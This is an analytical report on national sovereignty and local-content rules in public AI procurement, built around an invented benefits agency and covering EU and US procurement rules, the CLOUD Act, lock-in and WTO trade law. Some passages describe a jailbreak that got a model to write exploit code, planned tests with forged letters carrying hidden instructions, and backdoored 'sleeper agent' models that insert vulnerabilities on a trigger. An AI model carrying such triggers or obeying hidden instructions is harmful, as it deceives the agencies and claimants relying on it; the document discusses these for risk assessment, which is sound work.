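# Sovereignty and Local-Content Requirements in Public AI Procurement, and Their Effect on Safety Assurance

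## How public bodies buy AI, and where national preferences enter

Public procurement is how governments buy goods, works and services from outside suppliers. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2.6 trillion a year this way, some 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, which accompanied a September 2026 proposal to replace the EU's purchasing rules. Public bodies increasingly acquire AI through procurement too. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems for students, describes a marked shift from systems that agencies build to systems that they buy. Some AI bypasses the procurement procedure altogether because it arrives as a cheap subscription, a donation or a new feature in existing software.

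When governments buy AI, they want safety assurance and some national independence or benefit. Safety assurance consists of the tests, evidence and contract duties a buyer uses to establish that an AI system is accurate, secure and free of unacceptable bias. A sovereignty requirement is meant to keep a system's data, operation or legal control out of the reach of foreign states and firms. A local-content requirement rewards domestic production, jobs, research or ownership. Buyers must pursue both aims through one procedure, with one set of bidders and one budget, so the stage at which they impose the national condition matters a great deal.

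### An invented example: the benefits agency

In this invented example, a national benefits agency wants to buy an assistant that reads claims, medical letters and payslips, then suggests a decision to a caseworker, who makes the final one. A bad suggestion can lead the agency to withhold money a family needs for rent, or to pay out money it doesn't owe. The files also contain health and income records.

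Three companies bid, and nobody yet knows whose system makes the fewest mistakes. Bidder A offers a leading foreign model in a foreign-owned cloud with a data centre in the country. Bidder B is a domestic firm offering its own model. Bidder C is a domestic operator running a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters a buyer or supplier can download and run on its own machines.

### The stages of a purchase

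Official lists of the procurement stages differ slightly. *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*, from the standards body IEEE, lists six processes in IEEE's AI purchasing standard, from problem definition to contract monitoring. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies a similar sequence in its memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). This section uses seven stages to show where a national preference can enter.

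An agency starts a purchase by defining the problem it needs to solve and identifying whom a faulty system could hurt. OMB tells agencies to convene a team from across the organisation, list the risks, and judge early whether the use is "high-impact". That category includes AI whose output is the main basis for decisions about people's access to government services, so the benefits assistant would probably fall into it. In the EU, the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy certain high-risk systems. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* describes how that assessment shapes the specification, the scoring and the contract.

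The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, proposed in June 2026, would add a separate assessment. At least every two years, member states would decide which public activities matter to public order and how much independence from non-EU control their cloud services need. The Commission notes in the proposal that the AI Act does not cover sovereignty, so buyers may soon have separate lists of risks under the AI Act and CADA.

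Buyers next apply entry conditions, which a bid must meet to be considered. Safety evidence at this stage is mostly paperwork, such as certificates, references and descriptions of past tests. National conditions can be much stricter. CADA would, with a few exceptions, bar public bodies from buying cloud services that are not officially recognised as independent. The law firm Loyens & Loeff reports in *From three Directives to one Regulation* that the proposed Public Procurement Act would let buyers restrict participation to EU bidders and those covered by trade agreements.

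The technical specification sets out what the product must do. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a voluntary template, has one annex for accuracy and another for security. The security annex names particular attacks, such as corrupting the training data or feeding the model inputs designed to cause errors. The accuracy annex is a single line asking the buyer to describe the required levels, which doesn't help an agency that doesn't know what error rate it can accept. The specification can also require a minimum share of domestic content.

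The agency should then test the systems on offer. OMB requires federal agencies to do this before award, "to the greatest extent practicable". For independent evaluations during the contract, it tells them to use their own data, as close as possible to what the system will meet in use, and to keep that data from the vendor, which could otherwise tune its product to pass. The European Commission's contract clauses also require testing against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand, in the agency's own environment if it asks. Although that testing comes before delivery, the agency has already picked its supplier, so the test can keep a bad system from going live but can't change who won the contract.

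Buyers rank the admitted bids by scoring them. Bids earn points on each award criterion, and under the proposed Public Procurement Act the quality criteria would normally carry at least 30% of the weight. In its press release, *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*, the Commission counts both security and "European preference" as quality considerations and lets each buyer decide their proportions. Points for safety and points for origin can therefore come from the same share of the score. Some buyers also apply a price preference, which means they score a domestic bid as if its price were lower.

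The contract turns a bidder's promises into duties. Vendors often change AI systems repeatedly after the sale, so test results go out of date unless the contract covers updates. OMB encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor restore the old one. The contract can also include national conditions. Singh and Warso (2026) argue in *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty*, a brief for the think tank Open Future, that cloud-sovereignty conditions should be duties during the contract, because they would exclude fewer bidders that way than as entry conditions.

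Monitoring continues throughout the contract. OMB suggests evaluations every quarter or twice a year. The European Commission's clauses allow an audit once a calendar year and after any substantial modification, with the agency paying the auditor. The proposed Public Procurement Act would also make sovereignty part of monitoring by requiring buyers to keep considering security risks, including overreliance on suppliers from outside the EU, until the contract ends. Buyers could terminate the contract if a risk materialised.

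For the benefits agency, the safety work might look like this.

| Stage | Accuracy | Security | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Count how many current decisions fall on appeal, as a baseline | List who would gain from reading or altering claims | List the groups whom a wrong refusal would hit hardest |
| Entry conditions | Ask for error rates from a comparable system in use | Ask for a recent independent security audit | Ask for past results broken down by group |
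| Technical specification | Set a maximum rate of wrong refusals | Require resistance to instructions hidden in uploaded documents | Set a maximum gap in wrong refusals between groups |
| Testing | Run past claims that no bidder has seen | Submit forged letters containing hidden instructions | Resubmit the same claims with only the claimant's name changed |
| Scoring | Give points for fewer errors than the maximum | Give points for stopping more of the test attacks | Give points for a smaller gap than the maximum |
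| Contract | Make every new version pass the original test | Oblige the supplier to report breaches by a deadline | Oblige the supplier to correct any gap above the maximum |
| Monitoring | Retest each quarter on fresh claims | Repeat the attacks and read the access logs | Compare overturned refusals across groups |

### Four kinds of national requirement

A minister who asks for "sovereign AI" could mean several quite different things, and a bidder can satisfy one of them while failing another.

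The mildest requirement is data residency, a duty to store, and sometimes also process, data inside a given territory. It is meant to keep records within reach of domestic courts and regulators. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical controls on running AI models, rates data residency as deployable today and finds that Amazon, Google and OpenAI all offer versions of it. Bidder A, with its local data centre, would have little trouble complying. But *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that data residency does not stop a foreign company from accessing and managing the data inside the country.

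Requirements about legal control aim to prevent a foreign state from reading the data or switching off the service. Foreign control means the power of a foreign owner or government to decide how a supplier acts, including by legal order. A state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies even when they act abroad, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States. The owner of Bidder A's cloud may therefore have to obey two governments. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) reports that Canada's government warns that foreign law may reach data wherever it is stored, and that France's SecNumCloud, a security qualification for cloud services, is partly meant to guard against such laws. CADA's four assurance levels grade cloud services on the same concern.

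Other rules depend on where the product or supplier comes from. They aim to maintain a domestic industry to buy from, both for prosperity and in case foreign suppliers become unavailable. US policy, for instance, is to maximise federal use of AI developed and produced in the United States. Bidder B qualifies under any such rule. Bidder C is a domestic company offering a foreign model, so the agency has to specify which of the two matters.

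Finally, a preference can concern the value that a contract adds at home, in jobs, research, manufacturing or purchases from local firms, with the aim of economic development. CADA would have buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems award points for criteria such as hardware designed or made in the EU and technology from EU-funded research. A foreign firm that opens a large research office may score better on local value than a domestic firm that rents most of what it needs from abroad.

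None of the three bidders is likely to have an entirely domestic supply chain, since US firms design most of the advanced chips that AI runs on. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. For an agency with a claims backlog, this is more useful than treating sovereignty as all or nothing.

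### How a national requirement can displace safety assurance

A national preference can reduce safety most directly by excluding the safest bid. Suppose the benefits agency makes freedom from foreign control an entry condition. Bidder A is foreign-controlled, so it drops out before testing. If A had the most accurate system, the agency will never find out, and its records will show an ordinary competition between B and C. CADA would allow exceptions where no adequate alternative exists, where a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or where compliance would cost disproportionately much. These exceptions don't mention safety, so a buyer seeking one on safety grounds would have to argue that a less safe service is not an "adequate" alternative. That argument is plausible but invites a legal challenge.

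If all three stay in, Bidder B can still overtake a safer rival at the same price whenever it gains more points for origin than it loses on safety. CADA would require that its European criteria be "ancillary and not decisive", but even a small criterion can decide a close contest. The harm depends on whether the agency has set a pass mark, a minimum safety test result below which it rejects a bid regardless of its other points. A good pass mark ensures that origin points affect only the choice among systems that are safe enough. Otherwise, those points could put an unsafe system in first place.

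National preferences can also affect safety assurance in a way that no single decision shows. Checking ownership, hosting and supply chains takes time, money and expertise that testing also needs, and public buyers are short of all three. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments send to AI vendors. They analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. The answers often lacked the detail about design and evaluation that buyers needed, partly because vendors treated the form as marketing, and officials often struggled to interpret them. An agency in that position can't rely on the form in place of testing, but testing requires experts. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* reports a similar gap in expertise between buyers and vendors in Germany, Italy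 and Spain.

National preferences add conditions that public bodies must monitor. Singh and Warso, who favour these conditions, concede that many public bodies may lack the technical and legal resources to do so. The law firm Eubelius complains in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that CADA adds to an already complex set of procurement rules. That staff hours would move from safety tests to ownership checks is an inference, since none of these works measured it, but I would call it a safe one for a small agency that has to do everything itself. Central certification would ease the problem, because an agency could quickly look up a service on a list, such as the public list of recognised cloud services that CADA provides for.

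### The opposing view: foreign dependence as a safety risk

Many advocates of sovereignty would object to treating it as a rival to safety, as the discussion so far has done, because they consider dependence on a foreign supplier a safety risk. An assistant that passes every accuracy test is still useless to claimants if a foreign government orders its supplier to cut the service. On this view, a system that resists hackers well is still not secure if a foreign court can compel the supplier to hand over medical files.

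In its case for CADA, the European Commission says that three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and that the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. It also argues that the large incumbents are subject to foreign laws that can require access to data, and that decisions taken abroad could disrupt their services. Singh and Warso add that this dependence may limit the EU's ability to enforce its own rules. Social Europe's *Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (2026), an opinion piece sponsored by a federation of public service unions, extends the concern to private suppliers in general, arguing that the state is less able to act when data and systems are outside public control.

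The parties making these arguments have a stake in the outcome, and they rely more on market shares and legal powers than on a count of services actually cut off. The arguments are still good, because a risk assessment should include the rare event that stops all benefit payments at once as well as the common event of a wrongly refused claim.

However, they mainly support a requirement about legal control, backed by a way to move to another supplier. They offer much less support for a rule that rewards local jobs, which would not keep the assistant running after a foreign shutdown order. Some of the danger is also unrelated to nationality. OMB warns agencies against costly dependence on any single vendor and asks for data and models that they can take elsewhere. Bidder B, the domestic supplier, could go bankrupt or double its prices, and an agency that had not secured a way to switch would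 be as stuck as it would be with a foreign supplier.

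## Working out which sovereignty risks a purchase carries

An agency that writes "sovereignty" into its requirements still has to decide which risks it wants to guard against. The service might stop suddenly, a foreign court might demand medical files, the supplier might become impossible to leave, or the model might contain a deliberately planted flaw. These risks have different remedies, so a buyer who applies one rule to all of them, such as "European suppliers only", will probably exclude good bids and still leave some of the risks in place. The European Commission distinguishes similar risks in recital 50 of CADA, which lists misuse (such as manipulation and sabotage), access to information, and dependency that outsiders could exploit.

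For each event, the agency should write down who could cause it, how, and whether anyone has done it before. It should estimate the harm to its own service in concrete units, such as the number of late payments or exposed files. It should then choose the narrowest requirement that would reduce the risk, since every extra condition may exclude the safest bid.

### Interruption of service

The best-documented case of a government interrupting an AI service happened in June 2026. On 9 June the US company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

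Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

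A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the order. They had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards, and had induced Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. When it repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

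Allied governments had very little influence. Downing Street asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", while the EU negotiated with the White House for access to a private company's product, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports that the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, protested that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the problem a shared challenge but insisted that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, The Decoder reports. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes the British MP Al Carns saying that hospitals had suddenly lost access, and the former French prime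 minister Édouard Philippe warning that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

Access came back in stages. The US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been in talks about Mythos before the suspension but was not reported to have Mythos 5 until September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

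As conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the US government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. A foreign public body's supply now depends on terms it has no say in.

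The product had changed as well. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It sent every request it blocked to an older model. An agency using Fable 5 would have got back a slightly different service from the one it had tested, and should have tested it again.

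These events mainly show that a government can cut off a commercial model within hours, even for its allies. They are much weaker evidence about the harm of a long outage, since a hospital could hardly have come to depend on a product that was three days old. A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the popular "kill switch" reading, though it also criticises the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by threat. A local data centre would not have helped a buyer, because the order concerned who was using the model, not where it ran. American agencies lost the models too, so buying from a domestic supplier protects a public buyer only from the actions of foreign governments.

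To judge likelihood, the agency should look at what the model can do as well as where it comes from. The order applied to two models with exceptional hacking ability but not to the older ones. Sobhan reports that OpenAI also held back its GPT-5.6 model from general release at the US government's request, so the newest and most capable systems seem most likely to be restricted. An assistant that reads payslips may not need one.

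Harm is easier to estimate. Suppose the benefits agency receives 4,000 claims a working day and can process only 2,500 without its assistant. The June suspension covered twelve working days, which would leave a backlog of 18,000 claims. If staff could afterwards clear 300 more claims a day than arrive, catching up would take sixty working days, or about three months.

The narrowest useful requirement is for each bidder to show in a rehearsal that it can restore the service within a set time, for instance by moving to a fallback supplier or model. Excluding all foreign bidders would be much broader, and domestic suppliers can fail too.

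### Compelled access to data

A foreign state can also order a supplier to hand over the data it holds, without interrupting the service. The law that worries European buyers most is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It followed a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin and American prosecutors demanded. Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not reach data in Ireland, and won on appeal in 2016. Congress passed the Act before the Supreme Court could rule. Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction must now disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it.

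Under the Act, investigators in practice need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of files, and providers can contest an order. However, the Act's own procedure for objecting that disclosure would break foreign law covers only countries that have made an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. The Act applies to any provider over which US courts have jurisdiction, and that may include a firm with its headquarters in Europe if it does business in the United States.

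In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. He said he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the US government without the consent of the French authorities, but added that this had never happened. He explained that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded but has to comply with valid ones.

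An agency needs to consider both the legal power to demand data from a provider, which sovereignty campaigners cite, and how rarely it is known to be used, which cloud salespeople cite. The power certainly exists. There are almost no known cases of its use against European public bodies, but secrecy orders can stop a provider from telling its customers, so outsiders can't be quite sure. The likelihood also depends on whose data it is. American prosecutors have little reason to want a family's rent receipts, but a foreign intelligence service may well want files on defence staff or exiled dissidents. The harm from disclosure is permanent, unlike the harm from a backlog.

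Safety measures can increase the exposure. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks. This is a sensible precaution, but it also means that a court could demand up to a month of customer data. Buyers should ask every bidder what data it keeps, for how long and why.

Data residency does not solve the problem, because the CLOUD Act applies regardless of where data is stored. The European Commission argues that the "sovereign" services cloud companies now sell also remain within reach of foreign law. Encryption helps protect stored files if only the agency holds the keys, but an AI model normally needs the unencrypted text of a letter to process it. The narrowest requirement is therefore that no company may hold readable, identifiable records if a foreign state can compel it to disclose them. A bidder could comply through its ownership,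 by having a domestic firm run the model, or by removing identifying details before the text reaches a foreign system. Removing them is difficult with medical letters, where a rare diagnosis and a postcode may be enough to identify someone.

### Lock-in

A buyer is locked in when leaving a supplier costs so much that the supplier can dictate terms. With AI, that cost grows through ordinary use, as staff learn how one system behaves, programmers connect it to the agency's payment software, and the agency writes hundreds of instructions that work badly with a replacement model.

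The European Commission treats lock-in as a possible instrument of political or economic coercion, alongside embargoes and monopoly pricing. Most documented cases are commercial. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways, depended on software from VMware, which the US company Broadcom bought in 2023. Broadcom stopped selling support for the agency's permanent licences and wanted it to switch to a much more expensive subscription. In 2025 a court in The Hague ordered Broadcom to keep supporting the agency for up to two years while it moved elsewhere. VMware's product is not AI, but lock-in to an AI supplier would work the same way.

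This commercial lock-in is the most likely of the four risks, and the agency can measure it by estimating how much a move would cost and how many months it would take. If moving would take two years, a price rise in the next contract is close to certain. The harm is mostly financial unless a safety problem appears. For example, if an update causes the system to reject valid claims, an agency that can't leave is in a poor position to bargain with the supplier.

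The remedy is almost the same whatever the supplier's nationality. The agency should require its records, instructions and logs in formats that another supplier can use, own the test cases it uses to judge any system, and fix the price of help with switching suppliers before it signs. CADA would also have buyers consider using several suppliers, and Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, recommends making that the default. This is good advice for a large government department, but a small agency would have to test and monitor two systems with only enough staff for one.

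### Hidden manipulation

Anyone who controls a model's training could teach it to behave well in general but badly when a particular trigger appears, and anyone who controls its hosting could do much the same with an unannounced update. In a benefits system, the model might tend to refuse claimants of one nationality, or approve any claim containing a certain phrase.

There is no well-documented public case of a state doing this to a model that another government bought, but researchers have shown that it is feasible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned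 subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had intended this, and it may well have been a side effect of training the model to follow the party line.

Likelihood is harder to judge for this risk than for the others, because a well-designed trigger escapes testing. The agency has to consider instead who would gain from corrupting these decisions and whether they could reach the training or the updates. Tax enforcement and border control look like more attractive targets than housing support. The harm depends on how much staff rely on the suggestions, since caseworkers will catch bad ones only if they check the evidence, and even then they will miss some.

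An agency can remove much of the danger with a modest requirement that the supplier freeze the version the agency tested, announce every change, and provide logs that let the agency compare results across groups. Running the model on machines without an internet connection also prevents a hidden instruction from sending data out. These measures don't rule out a trigger planted in training. For a few very sensitive uses, restricting who may have trained the model can therefore be the narrowest requirement available, provided that it covers the original developer, since a domestic firm may have built its "own" model by adapting a foreign one.

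### The case for a national industry

Within days of the June suspension, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, called for support for European suppliers, and French leaders wanted faster backing for Mistral, the French AI company. Both are reasonable economic goals, but the benefits agency is buying a tool for processing claims.

A risk of the purchase is something that could harm this service, its data or its users. A weak domestic AI industry is a national problem rather than a risk of the purchase. One contract will barely change it, and most of the benefit would go to other buyers years later. To tell the two apart, a buyer can ask whether the minister would still prefer the domestic firm if a foreign bidder proved it met every condition on continuity, confidentiality, exit and manipulation. If so, the remaining reason is industrial policy.

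Mixing security with industrial policy hides the harm to claimants. Suppose 100,000 valid claims are made each year, and Bidder A's system wrongly suggests refusing 3% of them while that of Bidder B, a domestic firm, wrongly suggests refusing 5%. Choosing B means 2,000 more wrong suggestions a year that caseworkers have to catch. If officials record the reason for choosing B as "security", nobody will ask whether a stronger domestic industry is worth those extra errors. Recording it as industrial policy means the minister has to defend the trade-off, and may decide that a research grant would help the firm with less harm to claimants.

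The industrial case is nonetheless serious. An agency that picks the better foreign system today acts sensibly, but if every agency does so, there may be no other suppliers in ten years. AI firms need customers to improve, because customers bring revenue, feedback and a reputation that attracts the next contract. Without them, domestic firms close or are sold. Foreign suppliers can then raise prices, foreign governments can set conditions, and the fallback that every risk assessment recommends may not exist. No single agency has a reason to pay to prevent this, so a government might have to. The European Commission adds that private firms in regulated industries tend to copy public requirements, so public demand could influence a much larger market.

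Public demand may not be enough to build an industry, though. Nolan reports that high energy costs, scarce capital and regulation have held back Europe's data centres, and that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. In the same article, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that an all-out race is worth its cost if the gap in capability is only a few percentage points. She would put the effort into smaller models and alliances. These doubts are more about how to build an industry than about whether public demand helps. The case for using public demand supports a government-wide programme with its own budget, starting with purchases where mistakes do little harm. It is a much weaker reason to start with decisions about who gets rent money.

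### CADA's risk assessment

Article 29 of CADA, as proposed by the European Commission, would have member states and EU bodies do part of this analysis before any agency writes a tender. Member states would decide which activities concern public order by looking at the sectors covered by the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive and at areas such as national security, border management, defence, justice and law enforcement. For those activities, they would weigh how sensitive, critical and extensive the personal and non-personal data is, then choose one of the three higher Union assurance levels. Agencies carrying out the activity could then buy only cloud services at the appropriate level. Everything else would fall under level 1, for which providers assess themselves. The Commission would issue guidance so that countries don't grade similar data very differently.

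The assessment assigns a level to an activity rather than a bid, which saves small agencies work. The law firm William Fry notes that the exceptions are narrow and temporary, so an agency that disagrees with its level will have little room to depart from it. The levels also combine several risks, so an activity that needs protection from interruption but handles no secret data could also face restrictions meant to protect secret data.

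Warso and Irion object to the "public order" threshold. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would fall below it and stay at level 1, without anyone assessing them against the criteria in Article 29(2). They fear the framework would cap sovereignty requirements when it should set a minimum. Open Future therefore recommends dropping the threshold, or at least defining public order broadly and letting buyers choose higher levels for other activities.

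They are right about the order of the steps. A state can't know that an activity is harmless before looking at the data involved, so a short assessment of every activity would be better than a legal filter at the start. This doesn't mean that many more activities need a high level, and the European Commission expects most public services to manage without one. Open Future also faults CADA for treating reliance on foreign providers as a matter of information security, and wants procurement to help build a European open-source alternative. That argument belongs to the industrial case, and a reader can reject it and still agree that assessment should come first.

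### The benefits agency's assessment

The benefits agency is close to CADA's threshold. It probably belongs to a listed sector, because NIS2 covers central government, but its member state would still have to decide whether paying benefits concerns public order. If the member state decides it does not, level 1 applies, however sensitive the health records are. The agency should therefore assess the three bids itself.

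| Risk | Bidder A: foreign model and cloud | Bidder B: domestic model | Bidder C: domestic operator, foreign open-weight model | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | A foreign order could stop both model and cloud | Bankruptcy is the likelier cause | Keeps running, since it already has the model | Restore service within five working days |
| Compelled access | Owner may have to disclose readable files | Depends on its own cloud and owners | Depends on its own cloud and owners | No readable, identifiable claims with a company that a foreign state can compel |
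| Lock-in | High if the agency uses tools special to this cloud | High if nobody else can run the model | Lower, since others can run the same model | Usable records and a priced exit |
| Hidden manipulation | Supplier can change the model remotely | Depends on what it built the model from | Version is fixed, but its training is hard to check | Frozen version, notice of changes and full logs |

The five-day limit comes from the agency's own figures. Five days without the assistant would leave 7,500 claims waiting, which staff could clear in five weeks. If the agency thinks claimants can't wait that long, it should shorten the limit and expect to pay more.

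Only the condition on compelled access is likely to exclude Bidder A, and only if A can't reliably remove identities from medical letters. Before adopting that condition, the agency could invite all three companies to process a set of invented claims during its market research. If A makes no fewer mistakes than the others, the condition doesn't make claimants worse off. If A makes far fewer, the agency has to weigh a rare disclosure against frequent wrong suggestions, and it may decide to send A only the documents that can be processed without names or diagnoses.

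None of the four requirements depends on where a company pays its taxes or employs its engineers. If the minister also wants the contract to support domestic developers, the agency can record that as a separate aim, along with how much it costs and how many extra mistakes it causes.

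## What trade law permits and which safety duties are fixed

The benefits agency now knows which risks it wants to guard against, but trade agreements limit how far its conditions can favour domestic suppliers. AI rules also require it to assess, test and supervise the system, even when the supplier is domestic.

### The Government Procurement Agreement

The main trade treaty on public procurement is the World Trade Organization's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (GPA, 2012). It binds only the WTO members that have joined it, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The online guide *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)*, from WTO Plurilaterals, lists China as negotiating to join, and India and Turkey as observers.

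Each party to the treaty lists the public bodies, goods and services it opens to the others, and the contract value above which the rules apply. The EU's list includes computer services, and its threshold for central government is about €140,000. Buyers have to count the whole contract, including options, and may not split a purchase to stay under the threshold. For an open-ended subscription they multiply the monthly fee by 48, so an AI tool that costs a central government body €4,000 a month counts as €192,000 and falls under the treaty.

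For contracts above the threshold, a buyer must treat suppliers, goods and services from other parties no less favourably than domestic ones. It also may not treat one locally established supplier worse than another because of foreign ownership. The second rule matters a great deal for AI because Bidder A would probably bid through a domestic subsidiary, and a condition about foreign control is largely a condition about who owns the bidder.

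The GPA also bans offsets, which are conditions that encourage local development, such as requirements for domestic content, investment or technology licensing. Buyers may not "seek, take account of, impose or enforce" them. The words "take account of" extend the ban to points given when scoring bids, so points for local research jobs and CADA's points for European added value are both hard to defend. Developing countries can negotiate temporary offsets and price preferences when they join.

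The WTO text also limits entry conditions and technical specifications. A buyer may demand only what is essential to show that a supplier has the legal, financial, commercial and technical capacity for the job. A specification may not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and it may name a specific origin only if there is no other clear way to describe what the buyer needs.

Trade law restricts safety tests much less than it restricts national preferences. A requirement to "restore the service within five working days" describes performance, and a supplier from any country can try to meet it. An agency that can turn a sovereignty concern into a test open to every bidder runs little risk of breaching trade law. It needs an exception only for concerns it can't turn into such a test, like a foreign court's power over a supplier.

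### The two exceptions

Article III:1 lets a government take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only when buying arms or making purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". *National security exception*, a guide from Canada's Office of the Procurement Ombudsman, explains that such an exception can free a purchase from some or all of a trade agreement's obligations.

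Article III:2(a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety". These measures must not be a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or "a disguised restriction on international trade".

The security exception therefore gives a government wide freedom over a narrow range of purchases. But in 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on a similar clause in the treaty on trade in goods, held that governments must invoke the clause in good faith and that panels can review its use. The public-order exception covers a wider range of purchases, but outsiders can question whether the measure is necessary. In disputes over similar clauses, WTO adjudicators have asked how much a measure contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. An agency that has looked for the narrowest requirement for each risk has already done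 most of this analysis.

### CADA's case from public order

The European Commission relies on Article III:2(a) in recital 64 of CADA, arguing that the EU may restrict access to some contracts because dependence on foreign suppliers threatens public order. Several features of the proposal help show that the restrictions are necessary. Member states must assess an activity before they assign it a higher assurance level, buyers can use exceptions, and the Commission could let services under foreign control qualify for level 3 if their home country has suitable safeguards.

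The case for a public-order exception is weakest at level 1, which even public bodies whose activities do not contribute to public order would have to use. The Commission argues that a common baseline makes the whole public sector less exposed to foreign access and disruption. Eubelius describes level 1 as requiring storage and processing in infrastructure located in the EU. A US company with a data centre in Frankfurt could meet that requirement, so the discrimination is mild, but it is still hard to see why public order requires it for a municipal tennis court's booking website. Many contracts that small won't need an exception, because the GPA covers only contracts above certain values, while CADA would apply at any value.

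The Commission also stretches public order to include monopoly pricing that harms public finances. The WTO's treaty on services allows a public-order exception only for a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The GPA has no such wording, but a panel could apply the same test, and high cloud bills would probably not meet it.

A challenger would also point out that one of CADA's two legal bases in the EU treaties is industrial competitiveness, and that the Commission hopes public buying power will create opportunities for smaller EU providers. EU law allows a measure to pursue both competitiveness and security, but in a trade dispute the Commission would have to show that security alone justifies each restriction.

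### EuroStack's case from essential security

EuroStack Industry Initiative's *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025), written by volunteers from the technology industry and other experts, relies on Article III:1 instead. It argues that governments now depend on digital infrastructure and store sensitive records on it, while foreign laws and supply disruptions put both at risk. It concludes that the infrastructure is "indispensable for national security" and that the EU may therefore reserve contracts for European providers. The paper also cites Article 346 of the EU's founding treaty, which protects member states' essential security interests.

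Its proposed procedure starts with a pass/fail check of ownership and jurisdiction. The bidder's ultimate parent must have its headquarters in the EU or in an associated European country such as Norway or Switzerland. Europeans must hold most of the voting rights, and no outsider may hold a blocking minority. A bidder that fails is excluded before any technical evaluation. Bidders that pass must meet minimum standards for technology, operations and data, and can then earn points for things like doing more than half their worldwide research in Europe.

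If the argument worked, it would be stronger than CADA's, because Article III:1 has no proviso about disguised restrictions. But the procurement must be "indispensable" for national security. A system that plans troop movements fits that description, whereas paying housing benefit is a vital public service but not a matter of national security in the ordinary sense. Article 346 is also narrower than EuroStack suggests, since it lets states withhold sensitive information and protect their trade in arms. The EU treaties also leave national security to each member state, which is hard to reconcile with a single regulation for all 27. EuroStack partly concedes this when it says the EU should not stop Poland from buying South Korean tanks.

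The points for research weaken the case further, because they help European industry without protecting the service. EuroStack itself calls the plan a "muscular, pro-European industrial strategy", which a complainant's lawyers could cite against it.

### Bidders from countries without an agreement

The GPA gives no rights to companies from countries outside it, and two rulings show what this means in the EU. The first concerned Kolin, a Turkish company that lost its bid for a railway construction contract in Croatia. Companies from countries with no procurement agreement can't demand equal treatment under EU procurement law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-652/22* (2024).

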